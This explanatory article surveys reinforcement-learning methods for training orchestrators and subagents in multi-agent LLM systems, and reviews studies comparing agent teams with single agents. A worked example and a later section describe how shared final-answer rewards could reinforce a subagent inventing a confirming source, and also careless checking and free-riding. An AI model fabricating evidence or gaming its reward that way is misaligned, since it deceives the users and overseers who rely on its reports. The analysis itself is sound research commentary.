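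In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reported that the company's next model scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with a one-million-token window and no context management. The window was about four times the size of K2.5's, and the score beat both earlier swarms, apparently with a single agent. K3 is also a much larger model, so the longer window can't explain the whole improvement. But the K2.5 swarm helped partly by providing room to read more text, and a longer window does that too.

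Moonshot AI still offers swarms. Its *Agent Swarm* product page describes a K3 version with up to 300 subagents and still attributes the swarm's abilities to PARL. The page also repeats the 3- to 4.5-fold reduction in critical steps that Moonshot first reported for K2.5. Speed may turn out to be the more lasting reason to use a swarm, since longer context windows do little for it when a single agent still has to run its searches in order.

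### Charging the orchestrator for what it spends

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Monash University, keeps the subagents frozen but changes the orchestrator's reward. It trains a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator on about 7,000 tasks. The orchestrator follows a fixed loop in which it proposes a milestone, a checkable intermediate goal, and then writes a plan to reach it. The plan divides the milestone into subtasks, assigns each one to a subagent and lists the dependencies between them. The harness runs independent subtasks in parallel, and the orchestrator uses the results to choose the next milestone or finish.

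Liu and colleagues also changed how the orchestrator practises. An ordinary rollout shows the result of the plan the orchestrator chose, but not what another plan would have led to from the same point. Zhang identifies this as a basic obstacle to learning when to create subagents. E³-ORCH addresses it by building a tree of runs. After a complete run, the system returns to one of the milestones or plans, keeps everything before it, has the model decide again, and continues to the end. Both branches share a history up to that decision, so a consistent difference in their results is evidence about it.

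Each decision then receives three rewards:

- **Performance** depends on how many of the runs that follow the decision end in a correct answer.
- **Cost** is positive if the decision led to cheaper runs than the alternatives at the same point, and negative if it led to more expensive ones.
- **Completeness** is 1 if the harness could read and carry out the milestone or plan, and 0 if not.

The performance reward is more cautious than a success rate. If n runs follow a decision and k of them succeed, the reward is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in n runs:

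R_perf = 1 − B(k+1, 2n−k+2) / B(k+1, n−k+1)

B is the beta function, which comes from the method's initial assumption that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A decision with one success in one run gets 0.83, and one with four successes in four runs gets 0.996, whereas a plain success rate would give both 1. More surprisingly, two successes in four runs get 0.92, which is higher than the score for one success in one run. The formula rewards evidence that a decision can work, which is useful when most attempts fail, but it doesn't measure how often the decision works. Replacing it with the plain success rate lowered average scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

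The PARL reward has no term like the cost reward. Liu and colleagues tested the cost reward's effect by training without it. Token use rose by 82% on mathematics, 73% on simulated household and shopping tasks, and 24% on research questions, while average scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would barely have noticed the waste. Accuracy and critical steps are therefore not enough to rule out that Kimi's orchestrator wastes tokens, though this result does not prove that it does.

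The tree mattered more for accuracy. With ordinary independent rollouts, average scores dropped by 3.5 points on mathematics and by 4.2 on each of the other two groups, and token use rose. Feng and colleagues, whose subagents can ask for help partway through a job, also give the orchestrator detailed feedback, by training it on what its subagents report during the run as well as on the final result.

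E³-ORCH has no reward for working in parallel, yet it ran between 16.7% and 40.4% of its subagent calls in parallel, depending on the benchmark. The plan format seems to have the effect that Moonshot wanted from λ1. The orchestrator has to assign every subtask to a subagent, so it can't do everything itself, and once it has listed the dependencies, the harness can find the parallel work automatically. The format also makes the system more rigid. Kimi's orchestrator can answer directly, search for itself or start a group of subagents at any point, whereas Liu and colleagues designed E³-ORCH to put every task through milestones and plans.

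On seven benchmarks, E³-ORCH beat the strongest competing system by 0.7 to 3.8 points. This comparison is better controlled than Moonshot's because all the systems used the same subagents and tools, and the rival orchestrators started from the same model and used the same training settings. E³-ORCH's performance per token was also 1.16 to 1.59 times that of the best competitor, though this measure counts only the tokens subagents write, weighted by price, and excludes the orchestrator's own.

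The experiments also bear on whether an orchestrator depends too heavily on the subagents it was trained with. Liu and colleagues trained theirs with subagents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then swapped in the stronger GPT-5-mini without further training. The score on GAIA, the benchmark of research tasks, rose from 20.5 to 45.7, and E³-ORCH still outperformed the competing systems on every benchmark. The orchestrator had learned to choose between a weak, cheap subagent and a strong, expensive one from written profiles of their abilities and prices. During training, the cheap one's share of the calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on the household tasks. Because the profiles are part of its input, the orchestrator can take a new subagent into account without retraining. When Liu and colleagues added a third subagent to the pool, E³-ORCH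 improved, while MasRouter, a competing trained system, got worse.

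## Dividing credit when orchestrator and subagents are trained together

Assigning credit is simple when the subagents are frozen, but then they never get better at searching, reading or reporting. Developers can instead train them along with the orchestrator, often by using one set of weights for both roles and updating it on everything the model wrote in either. The grader still gives only one score, at the end of the run, so the training algorithm has to divide the credit among what may be hundreds of decisions by different agents.

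### One score for every agent in a run

Most of the multi-agent papers that Zhang surveyed use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Like Kimi's learning rule, it compares several attempts at the same task, making the text in the better ones more likely and the text in the worse ones less likely. The "advantage" of an attempt measures how it scored relative to the others:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

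R_i is the reward for rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

The simplest way to apply this to a team is broadcasting, in which every agent gets the advantage of the whole rollout for every token it wrote. Suppose the task is to find the year a bridge opened. In each of four rollouts, the orchestrator has a tentative date and sends a subagent to check it:

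| Rollout | What the subagent did | Final answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented a newspaper report confirming the date | Right | +1.73 |
| 2 | Found a real report, which the orchestrator misread | Wrong | −0.58 |
| 3 | Reported honestly that it had found nothing | Wrong | −0.58 |
| 4 | Looked up a different bridge | Wrong | −0.58 |

Broadcasting reinforces the invented report three times as strongly as it penalizes the honest report in rollout 3. It also penalizes the good research in rollout 2.

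Over many rollouts, these errors would cancel out if inventing sources were unrelated to success, but inventing sources can raise the average reward. An orchestrator that receives a report of "found nothing" may decline to answer and score zero, while one that receives an invented confirmation submits its guess, which is sometimes right. Further training would then reinforce inventing sources.

### Mosaic's reward for each session

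*Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to give each part of a run its own credit. It divides runs into sessions, each with its own context. In a normal session the model searches and reasons. In a compaction session it summarises its history to free up space, and in a subagent session it carries out a delegated subtask. All three types of session use the same weights.

Mosaic first adjusts the advantage of the whole rollout for the number of sessions it used. It ranks rollouts with the same outcome on a scale u, from −1 for the fewest sessions to 1 for the most, and multiplies each advantage by 1 − 0.2u. For example, if two of four rollouts succeed, GRPO gives the successes +1 and the failures −1. If the successes used three and six sessions, their advantages become +1.2 and +0.8. If the failures used two and five, theirs become −1.2 and −0.8. The shorter failure gets the larger penalty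 because it may have given up too early. When all the rollouts succeed or all fail, GRPO's advantages are zero, so Mosaic substitutes small values that depend on the session counts.

It then rewards each session for making the correct answer more likely:

r = Φ(after) − Φ(before)

Φ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer if it has to answer at a given point. A subagent's session is credited with the change in Φ when its report is added to the context the orchestrator had when it delegated. If the report raises Φ from −2.5 to −1.0, the session receives a credit of 1.5. The calculation requires a known correct answer and excludes the last session, which usually contains the answer itself.

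Raw gains differ by session type because a search tends to add information, whereas a summary is mostly meant to preserve it. Comparing all sessions with one average would therefore penalize compaction. Mosaic instead compares each session only with others of its type on the same task, measures the difference in standard deviations, and adds a tenth of the result to the rollout's advantage.

This would not fix the bridge example. A false report that names the right year makes that year easier to predict, so it would probably earn a good session reward. Mosaic would penalize an invented report that pointed to a wrong year only slightly. A session two standard deviations below average loses 0.2 from an advantage of 1.73, and a separate rule prevents session rewards from turning a positive advantage negative.

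Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,000 search tasks and tested it on the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training | One session | With compaction | With subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.22 | 24.80 | 21.64 |
| GRPO on single sessions | 31.99 | 34.68 | 31.91 |
| Broadcasting | Not applicable | 35.31 | 31.44 |
| Mosaic | Not applicable | 38.86 | 32.46 |

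The paper reports a relative gain of up to 10.1% over broadcasting. That gain comes from compaction, where the average number of sessions also fell from 3.17 to 2.35. With subagents, accuracy rose by only about one point, or 13 questions. The model trained on single sessions had never practised delegating, yet it scored 31.91 when it could use subagents, seven questions behind Mosaic. It also used fewer sessions, averaging 2.09 compared with Mosaic's 3.77. Broadcasting over subagent runs did slightly worse than not training on them.

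The differences in the subagent column are too small to show that joint training taught this model to delegate well. Mosaic did improve the quantity it rewards. In the subagent runs, the share of sessions that made the right answer more likely was 51.04% with Mosaic, compared with 41.15% under broadcasting, but accuracy barely improved. Xu and colleagues suggest the structure of the runs may explain this. Compaction produces a chain of sessions, while a subagent's report can affect several later sessions, so the report's immediate effect may be a poor measure of its eventual contribution.

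### Separating the split from the teamwork

A wrong answer can come from a bad split of the task or from a good split that the team handled badly. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) train an orchestrator, DEORCH, to decide in two stages how to split the task and how to use the team, so that each decision can have its own credit. The subagents stay frozen, so the method divides credit among the orchestrator's decisions rather than between agents.

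DEORCH first writes the subtasks and their dependencies without knowing which models are available. A separate program, the matcher, then uses earlier test results to estimate how well the available models could handle each subtask, and gives DEORCH a summary that doesn't name them. DEORCH uses the summary to choose how to carry out each subtask, while the matcher picks the models. The options are a single worker, several workers whose answers the system combines, debate, selection among candidates, or review.

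During training, DEORCH samples several splits of each task and tries several collaboration plans for each split. Suppose it tries two plans for each of two splits. Split A leads to one right answer and one wrong one, and split B leads to two wrong ones. Split A averages 0.5 and split B averages 0, against an overall mean of 0.25, so their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. Each plan is compared only with other plans for the same split. Under split A, the successful plan gets +0.5 and the failed one −0.5, while both plans under split B get zero. If the split and the plan shared one score, the failed run under split A would have counted against both.

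Wu and Lu added the parts of their method one at a time and measured the average score on eight benchmarks. Making both decisions at once under one reward scored 48.5. Splitting the decisions into two stages raised the score to 49.2, and adding the matcher's summary raised it to 49.6. Assigning credit separately raised it to 51.9, the largest gain, with the same number of training rollouts. Adding a penalty for worker calls, which applies only to the collaboration stage, then reduced the average number of calls from 7.78 to 5.35 and lowered the score to 51.5.

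Most of that performance seems to depend on how DEORCH splits tasks. When Wu and Lu kept the learned splits but gave every subtask to a single worker, the system still scored 50.4 with an average of only 1.68 calls. The low number of calls suggests that DEORCH often learned not to split a task.

### Removing one agent at a time

Another way to assign credit to an agent is to ask how the team would have done without it. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this for every possible smaller team:

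φ_m = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of agents, S is any team that excludes agent m, and v(S) is the score that team would get. The formula gives the average amount m adds to the score when it joins, taken over every order in which the agents could join.

Suppose subagents A and B both find the document that answers a question, and C finds nothing useful. Any team with A or B scores 1. A adds 1 to the score only when it joins before B, which happens in three of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is ½. B also gets ½, and C gets zero.

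The number of possible teams doubles with each added subagent, so 20 subagents make more than a million. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore uses a shortcut in its method, SHARP, which trains one model as both planner and workers. SHARP masks one subagent's work in a finished run, keeps everything else, and checks whether the final answer is still right. The change in the score is that subagent's credit. SHARP adds it to a reward for the right answer, which goes to every agent, and a reward for valid tool calls.

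The shortcut can give quite different credit from the Shapley value:

| What happened | Shapley value (A, B, C) | Masking one at a time (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B found the same document | ½, ½, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B each found half of the answer | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Masking gives no credit to duplicated work, even if the run needed one copy. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, no subagent can get negative credit in a successful run or positive credit in a failed one. The planner's credit is the average of its subagents' credits, with negative values counted as zero, so in a failed run the planner gets zero credit whether its subagents were harmful or merely useless.

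SHARP still improved on broadcasting. With the model Qwen3-8B, it averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a planner-and-worker method that broadcasts its reward. On one of the benchmarks, MuSiQue, adding credit for only the planner raised the score from 47.00 to 47.60, adding it for only the workers raised it to 48.00, and adding it for both raised it to 50.76.

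The share of harmful subagent calls fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share of useful ones rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. By this measure, more than 80% of the calls made no difference. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests many of them could be redundant. But a subagent that did excellent work also scores zero if the run failed for another reason, so the measure probably understates how many calls were useful.

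An orchestrator's decisions can depend on each other, just as agents can. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) show that judging each decision separately can miss improvements that need two changes at once. In their programming tests, a tool that tests and repairs code was useful only after another worker had written a program. Their method, IAPO, estimates the effect of pairs of changes as well as single ones, and the orchestrator trained with it learned to use the tool. Without the pair term, the orchestrator never learned to use it, and accuracy fell by 17.3 points on one set of programming problems and 7.2 on another. The workers were frozen in these tests, so dependence between decisions is a problem even when only the orchestrator learns.

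In Feng and colleagues' system, when a subagent asks for a change to its assignment, the model judges whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused the problem. The orchestrator would be at fault if it had set an ambiguous goal, but not if the user had changed the requirements halfway through. The model then writes advice for the earlier decision, and training moves the orchestrator towards what it would have done with that advice. This gives feedback on individual decisions, but the quality of the feedback depends on how well the model can diagnose its own mistakes.

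### Long runs and the branch not taken

Zhang makes two general observations about this kind of training and argues for them informally, without proofs. The first, credit diffusion, is that when all decisions share one final reward, any single decision's effect gets harder to detect as runs get longer.

Suppose a decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. With advantages of +1 for success and −1 for failure, rollouts that contain the decision have an average advantage of only 0.02. The standard error of an average over n rollouts is about 1/√n, so even with 2,500 rollouts the noise is as large as the effect. A run with 1,500 steps may contain many such decisions and one message that changes the outcome, and broadcasting gives them all the same credit. Most academic methods in Zhang's survey train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, so their results may make credit assignment look easier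 than it would be in a large swarm.

Zhang's other observation is that ordinary rollouts can't identify the value of a decision to spawn a subagent. That value is a difference between two averages:

E[R | G, spawn] − E[R | G, no spawn]

G is the record of the run up to the decision. Each rollout follows only one of the two branches. Other rollouts may have taken the other branch, but usually after a different history, so comparing them directly mixes the effect of spawning with the effect of that history.

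The problem is smaller at the start of a task, because every rollout in a GRPO group begins with the same prompt. If some rollouts delegate immediately and others don't, we can compare the two choices. We lose that comparison if the model almost always makes the same choice, and we can rarely make it later in a run, because few rollouts still share a history. Liu and colleagues create shared histories by branching, which requires extra runs. But their orchestrator has to delegate every subtask, so the branches can show which plan works better but not whether delegating works better than working alone.

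### Learning when to stop

Any orchestrator that ends its own runs gets some training in when to stop, since stopping too early or too late affects the final reward. Zhang's May 2026 survey found no method that trains this decision explicitly. Zhang suggested adding a stop action and training it on the task reward minus a penalty for continuing.

In November, Liu and Xiong published a method in which the orchestrator, at each turn, either calls a worker or stops and receives the task reward. Each call incurs a penalty of λ times the number of tokens it uses, divided by 32,768. At the lower of their two values of λ, 0.076, a call that uses 3,277 tokens has a penalty of 0.0076, so it is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.76 percentage points. When λ is 1, the same call has to raise it by more than 10 points.

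With the higher penalty, runs used 1,000 to 5,600 tokens, depending on the benchmark, down from 5,100 to 11,500. Some of that reduction may come from choosing cheaper workers, so it doesn't show how well the orchestrator judges when to stop. The runs were also very short, with at most five decisions each.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026) has a partial solution. It trains an orchestrator, freezes it, and then trains a small controller to decide during a run whether more agent calls are worth the delay. To collect training data, the system runs every planned call and checks at each point whether stopping there would have preserved accuracy. This makes stopping easier to learn than spawning, because a completed run already contains every shorter run that stopping early would have produced.

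### What a right answer can hide

Even with these methods, a careful checker is hard to distinguish from a careless one when training is based on final answers. Suppose one subagent reads the sources and approves a correct answer, while another approves it without reading them. Broadcasting gives both the same credit. Masking gives both zero if the answer stays the same without them, and Mosaic's session reward would be similar if their reports were similar. The careful checker gets more credit only in runs where it catches an error. If errors are rare, that advantage may be too small to detect, and a penalty for using tokens would favour the careless checker.

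If an orchestrator gives a vague instruction, a capable subagent guesses what it meant, and the run succeeds, training reinforces the vague instruction along with the good guess. Zhang also describes free-riding, in which a subagent contributes almost nothing but gets the same share of a team reward as the others.

Using one set of weights for every role could make invented evidence a bigger problem. In the first bridge rollout, the same update that makes the subagent more likely to invent a source also makes the orchestrator more likely to accept one without checking. There is no direct evidence here that Mosaic or SHARP taught models to invent sources or accept them unchecked. But their main measures are accuracy, number of sessions and contribution to the right answer, and a false report that helped would score well on all of them. A grader that compared subagents' claims with the pages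 they cite could detect false reports, though it would have to reread much of the evidence.

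## When splitting a task helps, at equal cost

A team of agents usually does more work than the single agent it is compared with. Anthropic's Research system used several times as many tokens as one agent, and according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, token use alone explains 80% of the variance in the system's performance. Moonshot published no token counts for Kimi K2.5's swarm. If one agent could have made the same gain with the same number of tokens, the gain is not evidence that splitting the task helps.

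### How much time parallel work can save

Amdahl's law comes from the design of parallel computers. It gives the largest speed-up possible from dividing a fixed amount of work:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers. Suppose a task takes one agent 100 minutes, and 80 minutes of that work can run in parallel. Ten agents finish the parallel part in 8 minutes, but the other 20 minutes of work must run in order, so the task takes 28 minutes, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even with unlimited agents it would take 20 minutes, so the speed-up can't exceed 5 times. By the same formula, the 4.5-fold speed-up that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5 requires a task in which at least 78% of the work can run in parallel.

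Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, predicted that teams of language models would have the same limit. They tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 small programming jobs. In the most parallel sets, 18 jobs were independent. In the mixed sets, ten jobs formed a chain, and in the most serial sets, 16 depended on one another. For five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about 3.6 on the most parallel sets, 1.7 on the mixed sets and 1.2 on the most serial sets.

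When the experimenters assigned the jobs, the speed-ups followed the predicted order. On the parallel sets, Claude Sonnet 4.6's speed-up was statistically indistinguishable from the limit, while those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of it. Amdahl's law covers only time, not token use. On the serial sets, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

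When the agents had to choose their own jobs, the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. The experimenters wrote the plan when jobs were assigned, and prompted agents negotiated without a leader when they were not, so neither arrangement is learned orchestration. A trained orchestrator assigns work centrally, as the experimenters did, but it also has to discover the dependencies, which this experiment supplied.

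### Where a task can be cut

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) proposes a test for where a task can be split. It represents an agent's run as a graph with one node per step. An edge joins an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's context would make the later action noticeably worse. The paper recommends delegating only where the graph has bridge edges, which are edges whose removal would break the graph into separate pieces.

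Suppose an agent compares what two cities spend on parks per resident:

| Step | Work | Earlier steps it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the first city's budget | None |
| 2 | Decide which budget lines count as parks | 1 |
| 3 | Calculate spending per resident | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Find the second city's budget | None |
| 5 | Decide which budget lines count as parks | 4 |
| 6 | Calculate spending per resident | 4, 5 |
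| 7 | Compare the two figures | 3, 6 |

The edges from step 3 to step 7 and from step 6 to step 7 are bridges. Cutting both leaves one piece for each city and one for the comparison, so two subagents can each handle one city.

The split also saves reading, because an agent rereads its history at every step. If each step adds one unit of text, a single agent reads 0 + 1 + … + 6 = 21 units. The two subagents read 3 units each, and the final step reads the 2 units it needs from them, for a total of 8. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases this total. The proof assumes that the whole graph is known beforehand, and the total excludes the instructions and background each subagent needs to start.

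If a fair comparison requires the same definition of parks for both cities, step 5 also needs step 2. The two halves are then connected through the edge from step 2 to step 5 and through step 7. Removing any single edge leaves them connected, so the graph has no bridges and, by this test, one agent is the better choice.

The test is too strict if taken literally. If an orchestrator lists 100 companies, looks up each one and merges the answers, every lookup depends on the list and feeds the merge. With two or more lookups, this graph has no bridges either, yet the task is ideal for a swarm because each lookup needs only one name from the list, which fits easily in an instruction. The amount of information that must cross a cut seems to matter more than whether the cut is a strict bridge.

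An orchestrator also has to guess the graph while the task is still running. Yuan and colleagues built a system called SAIGE that starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. The parent waits for the result, so the main saving is in context rather than time. They compared SAIGE with a single agent and three other team methods, all on the same harness. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were:

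| Benchmark | Single agent | Other teams | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code repository) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday assistant tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On the last two benchmarks, SAIGE read slightly fewer tokens than the single agent but wrote more, nearly three times as many on the research reports. The 18-point gain on everyday tasks is therefore some of the better evidence that splitting a task can be worth the tokens it uses. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SAIGE gained 2.9 and 12.1 points on these two benchmarks and scored slightly lower than the single agent on the two coding benchmarks.

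SAIGE is prompted orchestration with an added rule about when to delegate. Allowing more agents or deeper nesting didn't reliably improve its scores.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four fixed team structures on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Averaged over all benchmarks and team structures, using a team lowered the score by 0.3%, but the effect varied greatly between tasks.

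On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the average score from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings or assessed operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. To craft an item, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes it. One team used separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting. The first two agents were unnecessary, because the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory.

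Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold is better read as a tendency than as a rule for deciding when to delegate, because their results include exceptions in both directions. On office tasks, the single agent scored 62.9%, and a team of peers improved on that by 5.6%. On command-line tasks, the single agent scored 34.4%, and a team with a central coordinator did 19.2% worse, though that benchmark used only 20 tasks per setting.

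The budgets were not clearly equal either. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations. One passage of their paper describes total tokens as matched too, but another reports that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. If a team uses more tokens and still does worse than the single agent, that is strong evidence against splitting the task, but the extra tokens may explain part of the gain on financial analysis.

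Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. They expected the single agent to do at least as well, because of a result called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the correct answer, C is everything in the single agent's context, and M is the messages agents pass to one another. I measures how much information one thing contains about another. Agents write their messages from C, so these can't contain more information about the answer than C does.

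This holds only if the single agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela point out that a team could do better when a long or noisy context makes the single agent miss things. The argument also assumes that the single agent starts with all the evidence. A subagent that reads thirty web pages may find something a single agent would have had no room to read.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. They gave the same budget of thinking tokens to either a single agent or a fixed team that shared it. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, most kinds of team did better than the single agent. With 500, the single agent averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a debate, 37.6% for a chain of agents, and 34.2% for a planner with parallel workers, the design closest to an orchestrator with subagents. At every budget above the smallest, the single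 agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

Equal budgets didn't always produce equal amounts of thinking. On one set of questions with a 500-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as a chain of agents. In a single call, Gemini's visible thinking tended to stop well short of the budget, while a team's several calls produced more visible thinking. Some of the six-point lead may therefore come from extra thinking.

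Splitting can also hurt when the subtasks look perfectly well defined. In Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues' *WybeCoder* (2026), models write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs are correct. An ordinary program divided each proof into subgoals and gave each subgoal to an agent. These teams had a limit of 1,024 turns per problem, while undivided attempts had 512:

| Model | Undivided attempts | Split into subgoals |
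|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |

Three of the four models did better without splitting, with half the turn limit. But Gloeckle and colleagues saw signs that splitting helped with larger proofs about sorting algorithms, where the system kept making progress over hundreds of calls.

In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that fixed orchestration methods such as debate help more on harder problems. In their tests on programming, chess and mathematics, the largest average gain on any benchmark was 4.6 percentage points, using about two to four times the tokens of a plain answer.

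In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the best case for orchestration on a matched budget. They built a benchmark for orchestrators that create their own subagents, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to test whether a swarm's advantage came from its larger budget. For each of four tasks, they let a single agent keep reasoning and revising until it had spent as much money as the average swarm run. The swarm still did better at understanding many documents, writing long surveys and searching widely for facts, but not at finding the cause of software failures.

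On the surveys, a single agent scored 26.19 at its normal cost and 31.25 with the larger budget, while the swarm scored 40.50. Spending more accounts for about a third of the swarm's advantage over the ordinary single agent. The rest isn't all due to splitting, because the swarm could choose among six models for its subagents and the single agent had only Haiku. Gao and colleagues also tried only one way of spending the extra money, which was to have the single agent reread its own answer, and that is a poor way to find missing facts. Still, unlike the studies of fixed teams, this comparison tests whether a model can organise its own team, although the model was prompted to do so rather than trained.

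### Why the studies disagree

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* (2026) re-examines nine earlier studies and attributes much of their disagreement to what each study held equal. Two systems can use the same number of thinking tokens but differ in total tokens, money, time, number of attempts or use of tools. It is hard to equalise all of these in one comparison.

Choi and colleagues' study of debate shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The same thing often happened in the other studies. Teams beat a single quick answer in 123 of the comparisons that also had a baseline with several samples, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared against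 that baseline.

Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a team gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. A gain is ruled out only if a baseline that used no more of that resource matches or beats the team. If the team beats a baseline that used less but loses to one that used more, the results neither establish a gain nor rule one out.

The nine studies are a poor sample for judging orchestrators. Six are sceptical audits, and many of the comparisons involve debates in which every agent sees the same question. The figures from Kim and colleagues cover only the software and command-line benchmarks and leave out the financial tasks where teams gained most. The average deficit of 4.2 percentage points against sampled or budget-matched baselines is therefore weak evidence about a swarm that searches the web.

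*PACE* also explains why debates and searches should differ. If every agent starts with the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer. Communication can help when agents hold different evidence, when an outside check such as a test suite can reject wrong answers, or when the agents are different models that make different mistakes. The agents in the SwarmBench swarm held different evidence and were different models, while a debate among copies of one model about a shared question has neither advantage.

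Splitting a task doesn't always help, even when each agent has different evidence. In a test with a small Llama model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for each question among five agents. After debating, the agents answered correctly 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The same model answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it saw all the evidence in one call, using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

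### A team or more thinking

A customer can also spend the money on a higher reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* compared the two options on 50 web applications that agents had to build from written specifications. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 worked alone or led up to five subagents at once. The score is the average share of an application's tests that passed, and the costs are per application:

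| Model and effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 minutes | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 minutes | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 minutes | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 minutes | 93.2%, $122, 174 minutes |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant. Vals AI ran each setup once, and the margins of error include moderate gains in the other three cases. For Opus at maximum effort, for example, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +8.3 points.

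Even Sol's significant gain doesn't show that the team was a better use of money. The team scored higher than a cheaper single agent and lower than a more expensive one, so the comparison is undecided under the *PACE* rule. A straight line between Sol's two single-agent results gives a score of about 83.5% at the team's price of $3.07, close to the team's 84.9%. This is a rough estimate, because nobody tested a single agent at that price. The clearer benefit was speed, since the medium-effort team finished in less than a third of the time the maximum-effort single agent took.

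Most of the extra cost came from reading the same text repeatedly. Each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the harness resends both with every model call. In Opus's maximum-effort teams, the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. The total in Yuan and colleagues' proof leaves out this repeated text, which can easily exceed what a split saves.

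How the lead organised the work also made a difference. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within minutes. Opus's lead usually began with an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent builders and testers in successive waves, which limited parallel work. Both leads received the same short instruction to split the work, delegate it and check the result, so this counts as prompted orchestration, although either company may have trained its model to delegate.

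Anthropic's guidance in 2026 is to use subagents sparingly. It advises customers to merge many of their specialist agents into one, and a guide it published in January warned against building elaborate teams of agents too early. According to the guide, as quoted by panicdev (2026) in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, some teams spent months on such systems before finding that "improved prompting on a single agent achieved equivalent results". Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports the guide's estimate that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times the tokens.

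According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a harness's assumptions about what the model can't do alone "grow stale as Claude gets more capable", which is a reason to revisit old designs. A team of agents that once made up for a weak model may later add cost without improving results.

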